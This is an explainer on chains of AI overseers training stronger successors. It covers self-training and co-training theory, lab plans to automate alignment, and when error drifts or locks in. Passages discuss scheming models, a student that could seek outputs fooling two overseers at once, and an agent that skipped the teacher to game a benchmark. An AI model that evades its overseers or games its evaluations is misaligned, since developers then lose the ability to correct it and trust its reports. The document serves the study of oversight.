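# When a weak overseer can train a stronger successor without drifting

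## What it means for an overseer to train its own successor

An overseer supplies the judgments that a machine-learning model trains on, for example by labeling photographs, grading essays or picking the better of two answers. The overseer can be a person, another model, or the two working together. The model being trained is the student, and training adjusts it until its output agrees with the overseer's judgments. Usually the overseer knows more about the task than the student does, and the student learns what the overseer knows from those judgments.

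For some tasks no such overseer is available. Expert labels are expensive, and *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) points out that human feedback may stop being informative once a model reaches human level in a domain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, whose moves a human overseer would struggle to evaluate. One response is to have a model label data for a stronger model, or for the next version of itself. The newly trained model then labels data for the one after it.

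Researchers in semi-supervised learning, the study of how to learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, have proved theorems about whether an overseer can successfully train its own successor. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have made proposals that depend on this but have far fewer proofs.

### The loop

The procedure has four steps:

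1. The overseer labels or scores a batch of examples.
2. The student trains on those judgments.
3. The student takes over as overseer.
4. The cycle starts again with a new student, or with the same model and more training.

One pass through the cycle is called a round. A pseudolabel is a model-generated label that is treated as true during training. When the overseer and student are successive versions of the same model, the procedure is called self-training.

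Self-training is among the oldest methods in semi-supervised learning. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes its standard form. A classifier, a model that sorts examples into classes, first trains on a small set of examples with true labels. It then assigns its own predicted labels, called pseudolabels, to some of the unlabelled examples, usually those on which it is most confident. A new classifier trains on both sets, minimising the sum of the average error on the true labels, the average error on the pseudolabels multiplied by an adjustable weight, and a penalty on the classifier's complexity. The process repeats until no unlabelled examples remain or none of them passes the confidence threshold.

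The classical method keeps the true labels in the training set throughout, which gives it a fixed anchor. Language-model versions may have a looser one. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, self-improvement involves no ongoing human annotation or correction, but the automated loop can include separate verifiers, reward models and teacher models.

Over many rounds the overseer can drift, meaning that what it rewards moves further from the truth or goal it was meant to track. For example, a grader that slightly prefers long answers may train a student that writes long answers and favours length more strongly once it becomes the grader. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* raises the possibility that values could drift in the same way, with the rare misalignment in present models compounding as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". Lock-in is the state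 in which further rounds no longer change an answer. Designers want lock-in on correct answers, but a wrong answer can be just as stable.

### Why copying gains nothing

If the overseer labels every example in the pool and the student learns to match every label, the student gives the same answers as the overseer. Some loss functions will still push the student's stated probabilities towards 0 and 1, so that it repeats those answers with more confidence. Amini and colleagues point out that in self-training, a classifier that pseudolabelled the whole pool in the first iteration would produce a successor with identical performance. The standard method therefore labels only a portion at a time.

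Suppose an overseer answers 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. A student that copies the overseer perfectly also gets 800 right. A student that disagrees with the overseer on 100 questions gets 900 right if all 100 are among the overseer's 200 mistakes, but only 700 if they are all among the overseer's correct answers. The student can improve on the overseer only by disagreeing with its labels, so something besides the labels has to direct those disagreements towards the mistakes, or else improve the labels before the student sees them.

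The structure of the data may help a student correct its teacher's mistakes. Semi-supervised learning assumes smoothness, meaning that two examples in the same dense region should belong to the same class. If most photographs in a tight cluster are labelled "dog" and a few are labelled "wolf", a student that treats neighbours alike will classify them all as dogs. This helps when clusters match classes. Amini and colleagues report from earlier theoretical work that unlabelled data help only when the distribution of examples is related to the labels. The confidence threshold relies on a similar assumption, that most mistakes lie near the decision boundary. It also depends on a confidence score, which a small labelled sample may have biased.

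Limits on what the student can fit may have a similar effect. A small student, or one whose training ends early, can memorise few scattered mistakes and mainly learns the consistent patterns in the overseer's behaviour. But it can learn a consistent mistake, such as the grader's tendency to favour longer answers, as easily as it learns consistently correct behaviour.

Extra computation works differently because it changes the labels. An overseer that spends an hour on a question, or consults twenty copies of itself, may judge better than it does when answering quickly. Distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the output of a slower or larger system, then gives the student that better judgment with less computation. The student can copy faithfully and still improve on the overseer's quick answers, because the extra computation improved the labels it copies.

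The remaining source is information from outside the loop, such as a test that a program must pass, a proof checker, or new human labels. Knowledge from the student's own earlier training also counts, and it matters most when the student is stronger than the overseer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the weak-to-strong generalization hypothesis, which holds that a strong student outperforms the weak overseer that supplied its labels. Such a student may need the labels mainly to identify the task the developer intends.

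### The three schemes

In iterated amplification, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed, a person works on a hard question with help from several copies of a weak model. Distillation then trains a new model on what they produce together, and copies of that model help the person in the next round. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* describes a "virtuous circle" of this kind and gives the reason to hope it stays aligned, namely that every capability and behaviour of the stronger model originates in human supervision.

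A self-rewarding language model writes several answers to a prompt and scores them. Training moves the model towards its higher-scoring answers, and the updated model writes and scores the answers in the next round.

In a chain of oversight, developers use each model they trust to supervise a somewhat stronger one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a version in which Agent N and human researchers work out how to align Agent N+1, then estimate the probability that it is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is low enough, Agent N+1 helps assess Agent N+2. The plan therefore needs an Agent 0 that does not scheme and a small gap in ability between each agent and the next.

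### What the laboratories plan

OpenAI has committed most openly to a plan of this kind. *An Alien Mind* (2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's first priority as a plan to build an AI system that does AI research, use it to work on alignment in repeated steps, and keep people involved as AI improves itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for that system and says it could also do alignment research. Models already do much of the overseeing. In one of the two main kinds of alignment training that Pachocki describes, an evaluator, usually itself an AI, checks a model's actions against a written specification or constitution, and training rewards the model accordingly. But OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement with aligned systems, and Pachocki believes that no laboratory has solved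 alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in August 2026 that once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people, "we might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors". To begin testing this, the company gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

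The trial is encouraging, but only about one step in a chain of successors. Anthropic chose failures that existing tests can detect, partly because a benchmark can then measure whether a fix worked, whereas a human judge might miss an error. Anthropic did not check whether the gains last through extensive further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full report on the project, also warns that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models, and that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

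Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan gives the loop a narrower role. Because people will struggle to supervise systems more capable than themselves, Shah and colleagues supplement human oversight by having AI systems expose flaws in each other's output. They generally keep people involved in training, evaluation and monitoring. They say that, unlike OpenAI, they treat automating alignment research as a way to speed up the work, not as its primary aim. They also assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly when computing power and research effort grow gradually. A chain of oversight relies on much the same assumption to keep each overseer close to its student in capability.

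These plans mix different kinds of work. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical research, conceptual research (which includes deciding what to measure) and direct work on making a particular system more aligned, for instance by supplying its training data. An AI evaluator that scores a student's actions does direct work, and the theory of pseudolabels comes closest to describing this case. The theory fits the Sonnet 5 trial less closely, because Claude had to find methods and data by experiment after Anthropic forbade it to distil its own alignment into the target. Applying a theorem about classifiers to either case is an inference, and a less direct one for Claude's research in the Sonnet 5 trial.

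Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers the most extreme version of such plans, in which AIs do virtually all the work of developing more capable and aligned successors and also make the strategic decisions. For this to go well, the AIs must not be scheming, and they must be aligned enough and competent enough at the tasks that matter, including aligning the next generation. Such a handover may not be far off. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams in fields that include AI itself.

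### One round, many rounds and correctness

It is easiest to test whether one round helps, because an experimenter with the correct answers can compare the student with its overseer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses a common measure, the performance gap recovered. It is 0 if the strong student does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. With a small open model as teacher and a larger one as student, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, and a team of nine Claude agents then recovered 97%. The agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

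A high score also doesn't show where the gain came from. On mathematics problems, one agent skipped the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer, which was usually right. Anthropic disqualified the entry, but it is a clear example of a student improving without its overseer's labels.

Whether many rounds help is a separate matter, and a simple model shows why. Let e be the overseer's error rate, c the share of its mistakes that the student corrects, and n the share of its correct answers that the student spoils. The student's error rate is then

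e′ = (1 − c)e + n(1 − e).

Perfect copying is the case where c and n are both zero. Suppose instead that each student corrects half of the mistakes it inherits (c = 0.5) and spoils 5% of the correct answers (n = 0.05). An overseer that starts with 20% errors produces a student with 14%, and later rounds give about 11%, then 10%. The error rate levels off at n/(c + n), or about 9%. An overseer that starts below that level, with 5% errors, produces a student with 7.25%. The same training procedure can therefore lower the error rate when the overseer is poor but raise it when the overseer is good. Real loops are unlikely to hold c and n constant, since the mistakes that survive several rounds are probably harder to correct. Much of the theory of self-training concerns the conditions that keep c large and n small.

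The final answers may be self-consistent without being correct. Developers can measure how often successive models disagree without knowing the truth, but they cannot measure the error rate e that way. If disagreement falls to zero, the loop has locked in, and e could have any value.

The distinction matters in practice for alignment because nobody can safely run the true test, which is to deploy a powerful model and see whether it does serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish two outcomes for a team that fails to align the next agent. The team may find no solution and know it, or it may produce a persuasive safety assessment with errors nobody has caught. Agreement among the research agents offers limited protection against the second outcome, because agents that share weights, data and training methods are likely to make the same mistakes. If Agent N+1 will do alignment research,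 the team must assess its honesty and also estimate whether anyone will be able to evaluate that research well enough to judge Agent N+2.

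## The case from independent views: two classifiers that teach each other

A student can only improve on its overseer by disagreeing with it where the overseer is wrong. Giving the two different evidence is one way to produce such disagreements. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, developed a method based on this principle for examples with two views, meaning two sets of features that are each enough on their own to determine the label. A separate classifier learns from each view, and each classifier supplies pseudolabels for the other.

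### Course pages and the links that point to them

Blum and Mitchell tried co-training on 1,051 web pages from the computer science departments of four American universities. The task was to find course home pages, which made up 22% of the collection. One view of a page was the words on it, and the other was the words in links to it, which someone else usually wrote. A link that reads "my advisor" probably leads to a professor's page. A link classifier that has learned this phrase can label such pages for a page classifier, which then learns which words tend to appear on professors' pages.

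Both classifiers started from the same 12 labelled pages, three of them course pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier searched a pool of 75 unlabelled pages and picked the one it most confidently classified as a course page and the three it most confidently classified as other pages. Both classifiers then trained again on the shared training set, which now included these pages with their pseudolabels.

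Averaged over five runs, the page classifier's error rate on new pages was 6.2%, compared with 12.9% when it trained on the 12 labels alone. The error rate of the two classifiers combined fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. The link classifier improved much less, from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain few words. This was one task on one small collection, but the gains required only 12 labels.

Unlabelled pages help because both views must lead to the same label. Two pages with identical text must belong to the same class, and if one of them shares its link text with a third page, that page belongs to the class too. These connections divide the collection into groups, and one correct label determines the class of every page in its group. As more unlabelled pages are added, groups merge and the developer needs fewer labels.

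### Why random mistakes average out

Blum and Mitchell's main theorem has three conditions:

- There is a weakly useful predictor on one view. It marks a non-negligible share of examples as positive, and the examples it marks are noticeably more likely to be positive than the average example.
- The views are conditionally independent given the label. Once you know whether a page is a course page, its text gives you no further information about its links.
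- The correct rule for the other view belongs to a class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn even when random noise flips some of the labels.

Under these conditions, unlabelled examples alone are enough to turn the weak predictor into a rule of any desired accuracy.

To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose the weak predictor marks every page that contains the word "handouts", that 10% of pages contain it, and that 60% of those are course pages. Since 22% of all pages are course pages, the word appears on about 27% of course pages and 5% of the others. This predictor looks like a very poor overseer because it misses nearly three quarters of the course pages.

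Its mistakes have no pattern in the other view, though. Independence means that "handouts" appears on 27% of course pages and 5% of other pages, whatever the wording of their links. Suppose a link phrase occurs on 100 pages. The predictor will mark about 27 of them if the phrase goes with course pages, and about 5 if it goes with other pages. A learner that sees enough pages can tell these cases apart despite the predictor's mistakes.

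In general, let α be the share of positive examples that the predictor misses and β the share of negative examples that it wrongly marks. Blum and Mitchell show that learning is possible whenever α + β is less than 1. If the predictor marks a share c of all examples, a share q of the marked ones are positive, and a share p of all examples are positive, then

α + β = 1 − c(q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

A weakly useful predictor has q greater than p, so the sum is below 1. In the "handouts" example it is 0.78. The closer the sum is to 1, the more unlabelled data the learner needs.

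A student trained simply to match its pseudolabels as closely as possible can learn a useless rule. In the same example, the correct rule disagrees with the predictor on 20% of pages, while the rule "nothing is a course page" disagrees on only 10%. Blum and Mitchell's proof avoids this problem by adding the disagreement rate among marked pages to the rate among unmarked pages, so that the small marked group counts as much as the large unmarked one. On that measure, where lower is better, the correct rule scores 0.58 and the useless one scores 1. In the experiment, the fixed ratio of one positive pick to three negative ones served a similar purpose, and the results were sensitive to it.

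The weak point is the independence assumption. It is so strong that only four ways of labelling the pages are consistent across both views: the correct one, its exact reverse, all positive and all negative. The unlabelled data therefore nearly determine the answer, and the weak predictor only has to pick the correct labelling from these four. Blum and Mitchell took this as a reason to doubt that real web pages satisfy the assumption. Suppose that conference pages often offer handouts too, and that links to them usually say "slides". The predictor's mistakes are then concentrated on pages whose links say "slides", and the link classifier learns that the word is a sign of a course page.

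### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

Developers normally cannot learn a loop's error rate from how often its models disagree, but they can when the models use independent views. If two rules each misclassify 10% of examples and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% of examples and are both wrong on 1%, so nearly every mistake shows up as a disagreement.

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester turned this into a guarantee in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (2001). If the page rule disagrees with the link rule on a share d of the examples that the link rule assigns to a class, then with two classes and plenty of data, the page rule's error rate on that class is at most d/(1 − 2d). Disagreement on 5% of the examples limits the error rate to about 5.6%. The guarantee holds only up to a swap of the class names, because two rules that both label every course page "other"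 and every non-course page "course" agree perfectly. A small number of true labels is enough to tell whether the names are swapped.

The result also supports labelling only confident cases. Dasgupta and colleagues allow rules that leave some examples unlabelled, and they count errors only on the examples a rule labels. A rule that labels only a few examples may be almost perfect on those, even if its overall accuracy would look no better than a coin toss once the rest were labelled by guessing.

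*Bootstrapping* (Abney, 2002) proposed a milder condition than independence, called weak dependence, which allows the views to be partly correlated. *Fast Co-Training under Weak Dependence via Stream-Based Active Learning* (Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues, 2024) defines it to mean that examples of a given class have independent views with probability λ and may have arbitrarily correlated views the rest of the time. Under this condition, two rules that disagree on less than a share δ of examples are within 4δ/λ of one of the four consistent labellings. If λ is 0.1, disagreement below 0.1% puts the rules within 4% of one of these labellings, but disagreement below 1% only puts them within 40%, which is nearly useless.

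The averaging argument fails in this setting. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that the correlated part of the data can make the wrong labels fall as harmfully as if an adversary had placed them. They therefore let the learner request true labels when the two views' rules disagree, since at least one must be wrong there, and when the rules agree but put almost everything in one class. For many kinds of rule, the number of true labels the learner needs does not depend on the required accuracy.

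### Expansion in place of independence

Independence also means that co-training shouldn't need repeated rounds, because one pass from the weak predictor to a good learner on the other view is enough. In *Co-Training and Expansion* (2004), Balcan, Blum and Yang found a condition much weaker than independence under which repeated rounds do help.

Their classifiers either mark an example as positive with confidence or give no opinion. The positive examples are ε-expanding if, for every pair of confident sets that the two classifiers might have,

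Pr(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε × min[Pr(both are confident), Pr(neither is confident)].

The examples on which exactly one classifier is confident are the ones where it can teach the other. Expansion guarantees that such examples exist until the classifiers have covered the whole class. Without it, the pair could reach a point where they recognise exactly the same pages and have nothing left to exchange, with much of the class still uncovered. (Later theorems on self-training apply expansion to neighbouring examples in a single set of features.)

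Balcan and colleagues illustrate the condition with clusters. Suppose page texts and link texts each fall into clusters, and a learner gives everything in a cluster the same label. Independence would require every positive text cluster to occur with every positive link cluster, but suppose each text cluster occurs with only three link clusters. From one labelled page, the learner can label that page's whole text cluster, then the three link clusters that occur with it, then perhaps six more text clusters, and so on. A single pass would stop after the first few clusters, but repeated rounds reach the whole class if the connections form an expanding graph, as random connections of this kind almost always do.

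The number of rounds needed is at most on the order of

(1/ε) log(1/e) + (1/ε)(1/ρ),

where e is the error rate the developer wants at the end and ρ is the share of examples that the starting classifiers already recognise. Coverage grows by at least a constant factor per round until it passes half of the class, and after that the uncovered remainder shrinks steadily. Because e appears inside a logarithm, high final accuracy costs few extra rounds. Weak expansion or a tiny starting set costs many more.

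This result requires that a classifier never be confident and wrong. Some simple learners can manage this. If the true class is a rectangle, for example, a learner can output the smallest rectangle that encloses the positive examples it has seen, which never includes a negative one. The learners must also recognize nearly all the positive examples. With ε at 0.1 and a target error of 1%, each training run may miss at most one in 8,000 of the positive examples it draws on. Modern neural networks meet neither requirement, so we need to know what happens when a classifier is sometimes confident and wrong.

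### The rise and the fall

Balcan and colleagues examined this case with a rough model, not a theorem. Let cov be the share of the right class that at least one classifier marks as positive, and opp the share of the wrong class that it also marks. Suppose the two views disagree on a share η of examples, so that this share of each expansion leaks into the other class. Coverage then changes from round i to round i + 1 as follows, with both values capped at 1:

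covᵢ₊₁ = covᵢ(1 + ε(1 − covᵢ)) + η(oppᵢ₊₁ − oppᵢ)

oppᵢ₊₁ = oppᵢ(1 + ε(1 − oppᵢ)) + η(covᵢ₊₁ − covᵢ)

In each line, the first term is ordinary expansion, which slows as a class fills up. The last term is the leak from the other class. Once a few wrong examples have leaked in, they expand just as the right ones do.

The damage is small at first. Suppose coverage doubles each round and 1% of each expansion goes to the wrong class. Wrong coverage then doubles too, and also gains 1% of the previous round's right coverage, so its ratio to right coverage grows by half a percentage point per round. After k doublings, wrong coverage is about k/2 percent of right coverage, or 3% after six doublings.

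The trouble starts when the right class is nearly full. Its coverage can't grow much further, but wrong coverage still has plenty of room and keeps growing exponentially. If the classes are equally large, overall accuracy is (1 + cov − opp)/2, so it rises only while cov grows faster than opp. Subtracting one recurrence from the other gives

(change in cov) − (change in opp) = ε(cov − opp)(1 − cov − opp) / (1 + η).

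As long as cov remains larger than opp, this is positive when cov + opp is below 1 and negative when the sum is above 1. Accuracy therefore rises until the two coverages sum to 1, then falls.

The table shows the recurrences with ε = 1, η = 0.01 and a start at 0.1% of the right class.

| Round | Right class marked | Wrong class marked | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0% | 50% |
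| 6 | 6% | 0.2% | 53% |
| 9 | 40% | 2% | 69% |
| 11 | 87% | 9% | 89% |
| 12 | 98% | 17% | 91% |
| 13 | 100% | 31% | 84% |
| 14 | 100% | 53% | 74% |
| 16 | 100% | 95% | 52% |

Lower noise raises peak accuracy but doesn't prevent the later fall. From the same starting point, accuracy peaks at about 66% when η is 0.1 and at about 98% when η is 0.001. In all three cases it ends near 50%, with both classifiers labeling almost everything positive.

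To test the model, Balcan and colleagues ran simulations at the same noise rates, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They built graphs with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view and connected each cluster in one view to three in the other. Each connection went to the opposite class with probability η. As predicted, coverage of the right class grew exponentially, accuracy on the wrong class collapsed somewhat later, and overall accuracy began to drop roughly where the two curves crossed.

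The model does suggest when to stop. If the classes are equal in size, cov + opp reaches 1 when the classifiers have marked half of all examples, and a developer can count the marked examples without any true labels. But this works only if the developer knows from outside information how large the right class is.

The fall also depends on the recurrences never removing a pseudolabel, which may not be true of real training. A wrong pseudolabel stays and produces others, however many correct ones surround it. If a student could overturn a label when most similar examples contradicted it, the curve would be different.

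### Two models in place of two views

Few real tasks come with two natural views, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, analysed pairs of classifiers that use the same features but different learning algorithms. They argue that the method needs the two classifiers to disagree. Without disagreement, co-training reduces to self-training.

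Wang and Zhou prove that a classifier will improve on its starting error rate if its average disagreement with its partner, minus the partner's average error rate, exceeds half of that starting rate. If both classifiers start with a 20% error rate and the partner stays there, their disagreement must exceed 30% for the guarantee to hold. They would disagree on 32% of examples if their mistakes were independent, so even independence exceeds the threshold by only two percentage points. As the first classifier improves, disagreement falls and the guarantee stops applying. Wang and Zhou also prove that error rates and disagreement level off after a number of rounds, which explains why the gains stop in practice.

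*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) revives the idea with language models, treating a mathematics question and its paraphrase as two views. The model answers each version several times, and its most common answer to one becomes the pseudolabel for the other. Trained this way, the open model Qwen3-8B-Base scored 93.7% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 89.8% when it learned from its majority answer to the original wording alone. On a harder competition set, it scored slightly lower than with the original wording alone. Because the same model answers both versions, a paraphrase may correct a misreading of the question but probably wouldn't correct a false belief about the mathematics.

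Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, go further and use two models with separate weights, each trained towards the other's majority answer. In a simplified version with one question and one possible wrong answer, both models end up right if their starting chances of being right add up to more than 1, and both end up wrong if the sum is less than 1. A model that learns from its own majority answer needs a starting chance above one half to end up right.

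In their example, one model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, and its partner has the opposite strengths, so the two accuracies sum to 1.1 on every question. Both models finish with every answer correct, whereas each would end at 50% alone. If the 20% were 5% instead, the sum would be 0.95, and both models would finish with every answer wrong, including the half that each would have got right alone. Exchanging labels makes the two models more likely to end up agreeing, but whether they agree on the right answers depends on their starting accuracies.

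The exchange mostly helped in the experiments. Yang and colleagues trained four models from the Qwen and Llama families on mathematics problems without answers, pairing models from different families and rewording the questions for one model in each pair. Average scores on seven tests rose by 3.0 to 7.9 percentage points, slightly more than when the same models trained with the correct answers. The pairs also beat models that learned from their own majority answers with the same total computation, so extra computation does not explain the gain. Pairs from the same family agreed more often and gained less.

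### What two AI overseers would need

None of these papers studied AI systems that supervise the alignment of other AI systems, so applying their results to such a scheme is an inference. The main lesson is that two models don't provide independent views just because they have different names. Suppose that two models from different companies read the same transcript of an agent's work. They have the same evidence, and they probably learned from much of the same text. A persuasive but false explanation in the transcript may well convince both, which is the kind of shared mistake that independence rules out. Researchers can measure how often real language models make the same errors.

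Real separation would have to come from the evidence or the training. One overseer might read an agent's code while the other sees only how the program behaves when it runs. A misleading comment in the code could then fool the first overseer but not the second. But each view also has to contain enough information to make the judgment, which is harder to arrange. If a program misbehaves only on a rare input, an overseer that watches ordinary runs can't detect this, and its confident approval becomes a wrong pseudolabel for the other overseer.

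The theorems also assume that the examples come from a fixed distribution and aren't chosen to affect the outcome. A scheming student could look for outputs that fool both overseers at once, and training could push even a student with no such intent toward those outputs, since it rewards whatever both overseers approve. A low rate of shared mistakes on ordinary work might then be a poor guide to the rate on the work that matters most.

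In Balcan and colleagues' model, the two classifiers agree on nearly everything by the time their accuracy has fallen back to half, so growing agreement is no reason for a developer to relax. When two overseers with sufficient views disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so those are good cases to send to a person. To find the mistakes that both make, the developer also has to check some of the cases on which they agree.

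## The case from clustered data: correct neighbours outvote wrong labels

In Balcan and colleagues' model of co-training, accuracy collapses because a wrong pseudolabel stays in the training set no matter how many correct ones surround it. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves that a student can get rid of wrong pseudolabels if training also pushes it to give similar examples the same answer. If a few photographs in a cluster of dogs are labelled "wolf", for example, such a student can't keep those labels without contradicting many correct ones. The proof requires only one overseer and one set of features.

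### Neighbours, expansion and separation

The theory starts from alterations that should not change the label, such as cropping a photograph or shifting its colours. Two examples are neighbours if some image lies within a small distance r of an altered version of each. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set V contains the members of V and all their neighbours.

A class i satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set V that makes up at most a share a of the class has

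Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c × Pᵢ(V), 1},

where Pᵢ is the share of the class that a set contains. With a = 0.16 and c = 6, any 2% of dog photographs must have a neighbourhood that covers at least 12% of dog photographs. This has to be true of every such set, including the most awkward one. Balcan and colleagues' version of expansion linked two views of the same example, whereas this one links different examples that look alike.

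Separation limits the separation error μ, the share of examples for which some permitted alteration changes the correct label. A photograph of a dog beside a cat counts towards μ if a crop can leave only the cat.

Neither condition requires tight clusters. Wei and colleagues analyse Gaussian clouds, where examples scatter around a centre equally in all directions. Suppose the clouds have 10,000 dimensions and are scaled so that a typical example lies at distance 1 from its centre. Two random examples of the same class are then about 1.4 apart, but the centres of different classes need only be on the order of 0.03 apart for μ to be negligible. With r at 0.005, every set of up to half a class has a neighbourhood at least 1.5 times its size. With r at 0.015, sets of up to 16% of a class expand sixfold.

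At those distances no two training examples are likely to be neighbours, so the argument uses neighbours that could occur, whether or not anyone has collected them. To check that such neighbours exist for realistic pictures, Wei and colleagues searched the images that a generator called BigGAN can produce. They show misclassified images with close neighbours that the classifier gets right, while the nearest images in a training set of 100,000 are much further away. The student never sees most of these neighbours, so the argument relies on a neural network staying consistent on images outside its training set. Under that assumption, the number of unlabelled examples needed does not grow exponentially with the dimension, whereas it does for methods that compare training examples directly.

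### The objective and the guarantee

Let e be the overseer's error rate, D the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the pseudolabels, and I the share on which some permitted alteration changes the student's answer. Wei and colleagues' student minimises

(c + 1)/(c − 1) × D + 2c/(c − 1) × I − e.

The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect which student wins. With c = 6, the weights are 1.4 on disagreement and 2.4 on inconsistency.

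Their theorem has two conditions besides separation. The overseer must mislabel less than a third of every class, and sets no larger than its mistakes in the worst class must expand by a factor greater than 3. The student's error rate e′ then satisfies

e′ ≤ 2e/(c − 1) + 2cμ/(c − 1).

Here c is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1 divided by the overseer's error rate on its worst class, because no set can expand beyond the whole class. The threshold is 3 because 2/(c − 1) falls below 1 when c exceeds 3, which makes the bound on inherited error smaller than the overseer's error.

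Suppose the overseer is wrong on 15% of examples, c is 6 and μ is 0.005. A perfectly accurate classifier would score at most 0.072 on the objective, mostly for contradicting the overseer's mistakes. A student that copies every pseudolabel never disagrees with the overseer, but it scores at least 0.15 because it answers inconsistently wherever a mislabelled example neighbours a correctly labelled one. Wei and colleagues prove that no classifier's error rate can exceed its score. The student that minimises the objective scores no higher than the accurate classifier, so its error rate is at most 7.2%.

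### Counting the votes

The proof is easiest to follow for a student that is perfectly consistent and differs from the pseudolabels exactly as often as the true labels do. For example, suppose the overseer labels 150 of 1,000 dog photographs "wolf", and c is 6.

Suppose the student keeps 40 of the 150 mistakes. The neighbourhood of those 40 photographs contains at least 240 dogs. At most 150 of them have the wrong label, so at least 90 have the correct one. The consistent student must call those 90 dogs wolves too, so it disagrees with the overseer on them as well as on the 110 mistakes it has corrected. That makes at least 200 disagreements, but the correct answers disagree with the overseer on only 150 photographs, so the student can't have kept 40 mistakes.

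In general, let m be the number of mistakes and v the number the student keeps. The student contradicts at least cv − m correct labels and m − v wrong ones, which add up to (c − 1)v. Since it contradicts m labels in total, v can be at most m/(c − 1), which is 30 in the example. At least 120 of the student's 150 disagreements therefore correct mistakes, and at most 30 spoil correct answers. Its error is at most 30 + 30 = 60 photographs, or 2m/(c − 1). The full proof allows some inconsistency, which produces the term with μ.

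Training here favours correct labels, without using the truth directly, because they are more common in the neighbourhood. The two conditions ensure this around every sizeable group of mistakes.

With stronger expansion, the student needs the overseer's labels only to settle which group is which, as with two independent views. Wei and colleagues show that if every set of up to half of a class expands by a factor c greater than 1, a student trained only to be consistent and to assign every label often enough finds the classes with an error rate of at most μ times the larger of 2 and c/(c − 1). In the example, that bound is 1%.

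### Repeating the round

Wei and colleagues' theorem covers one round. Making the student the next overseer and applying the bound again is an inference from their theorem, not a result they prove. If c stays fixed, the bound falls towards

2cμ/(c − 3),

and its distance from that floor shrinks by a factor of 2/(c − 1) per round. With two equally common classes, c = 6, μ = 0.005 and a starting error of 15% in each class, the bounds after one, two and three rounds are 7.2%, 4.1% and 2.8%, and the floor is 2%.

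The conditions must hold again in every round, including the easily overlooked one on the worst class. After the first round, the remaining mistakes, 7.2% of all examples, could all lie in one of the two classes, which would give that class an error rate of 14.4%. This is still below one sixth, so c = 6 remains valid. With ten equal classes, however, the same mistakes could amount to 72% of one class, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The table compares two overseers for the two-class case. Both start with 15% errors, but the second makes all its mistakes in one class. For each later round, the calculation assumes the worst-case distribution of mistakes between the classes.

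| Round | Bound if mistakes start evenly spread | Bound if one class has them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 12.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 3.8% |

The student must also come close to minimising the objective on all the data, not only on its training set. If it misses the minimum by 0.01 each time, the floor in the example rises from 2% to about 3.7%. And the examples must keep coming from the same distribution, with the same alterations remaining harmless. (Self-training on data that change from round to round needs a different analysis.)

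The floor rises sharply as expansion decreases. With μ still at 0.005, it is 4% when c is 4, 7% when c is 3.5 and 31% when c is 3.1. If the overseer starts below the floor, the theorem doesn't guarantee that its student will improve on it. For an overseer with a 1% error rate, the student's bound is 1.6%, so the student could do worse.

### Mistakes that no round corrects

The definition of expansion also implies that a student that answers consistently on all neighbours can keep making a mistake only in a region that doesn't expand. Suppose such a student mislabels a set V of dogs. Any dog that neighbours V must get the same wrong answer, so it already belongs to V. Within the class, the neighbourhood of V is therefore just V, and its expansion factor is exactly 1. The class then fails the expansion condition, unless V is too large for the condition to cover.

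Suppose 50 of the 1,000 dog photographs come from a thermal camera. No crop or colour shift turns an ordinary photograph into a thermal image, so the 50 have no neighbours among the other 950. The overseer labels all 50 "wolf". If the student keeps these labels, it has no disagreements or inconsistencies on the thermal images. Correcting them would add 50 disagreements without improving consistency, so the objective favours the mistake. The student passes the same 50 labels to its successor, and the objective again favours keeping them. After a hundred rounds, the error rate on dogs is still at least 5%, even though the last several models agree perfectly.

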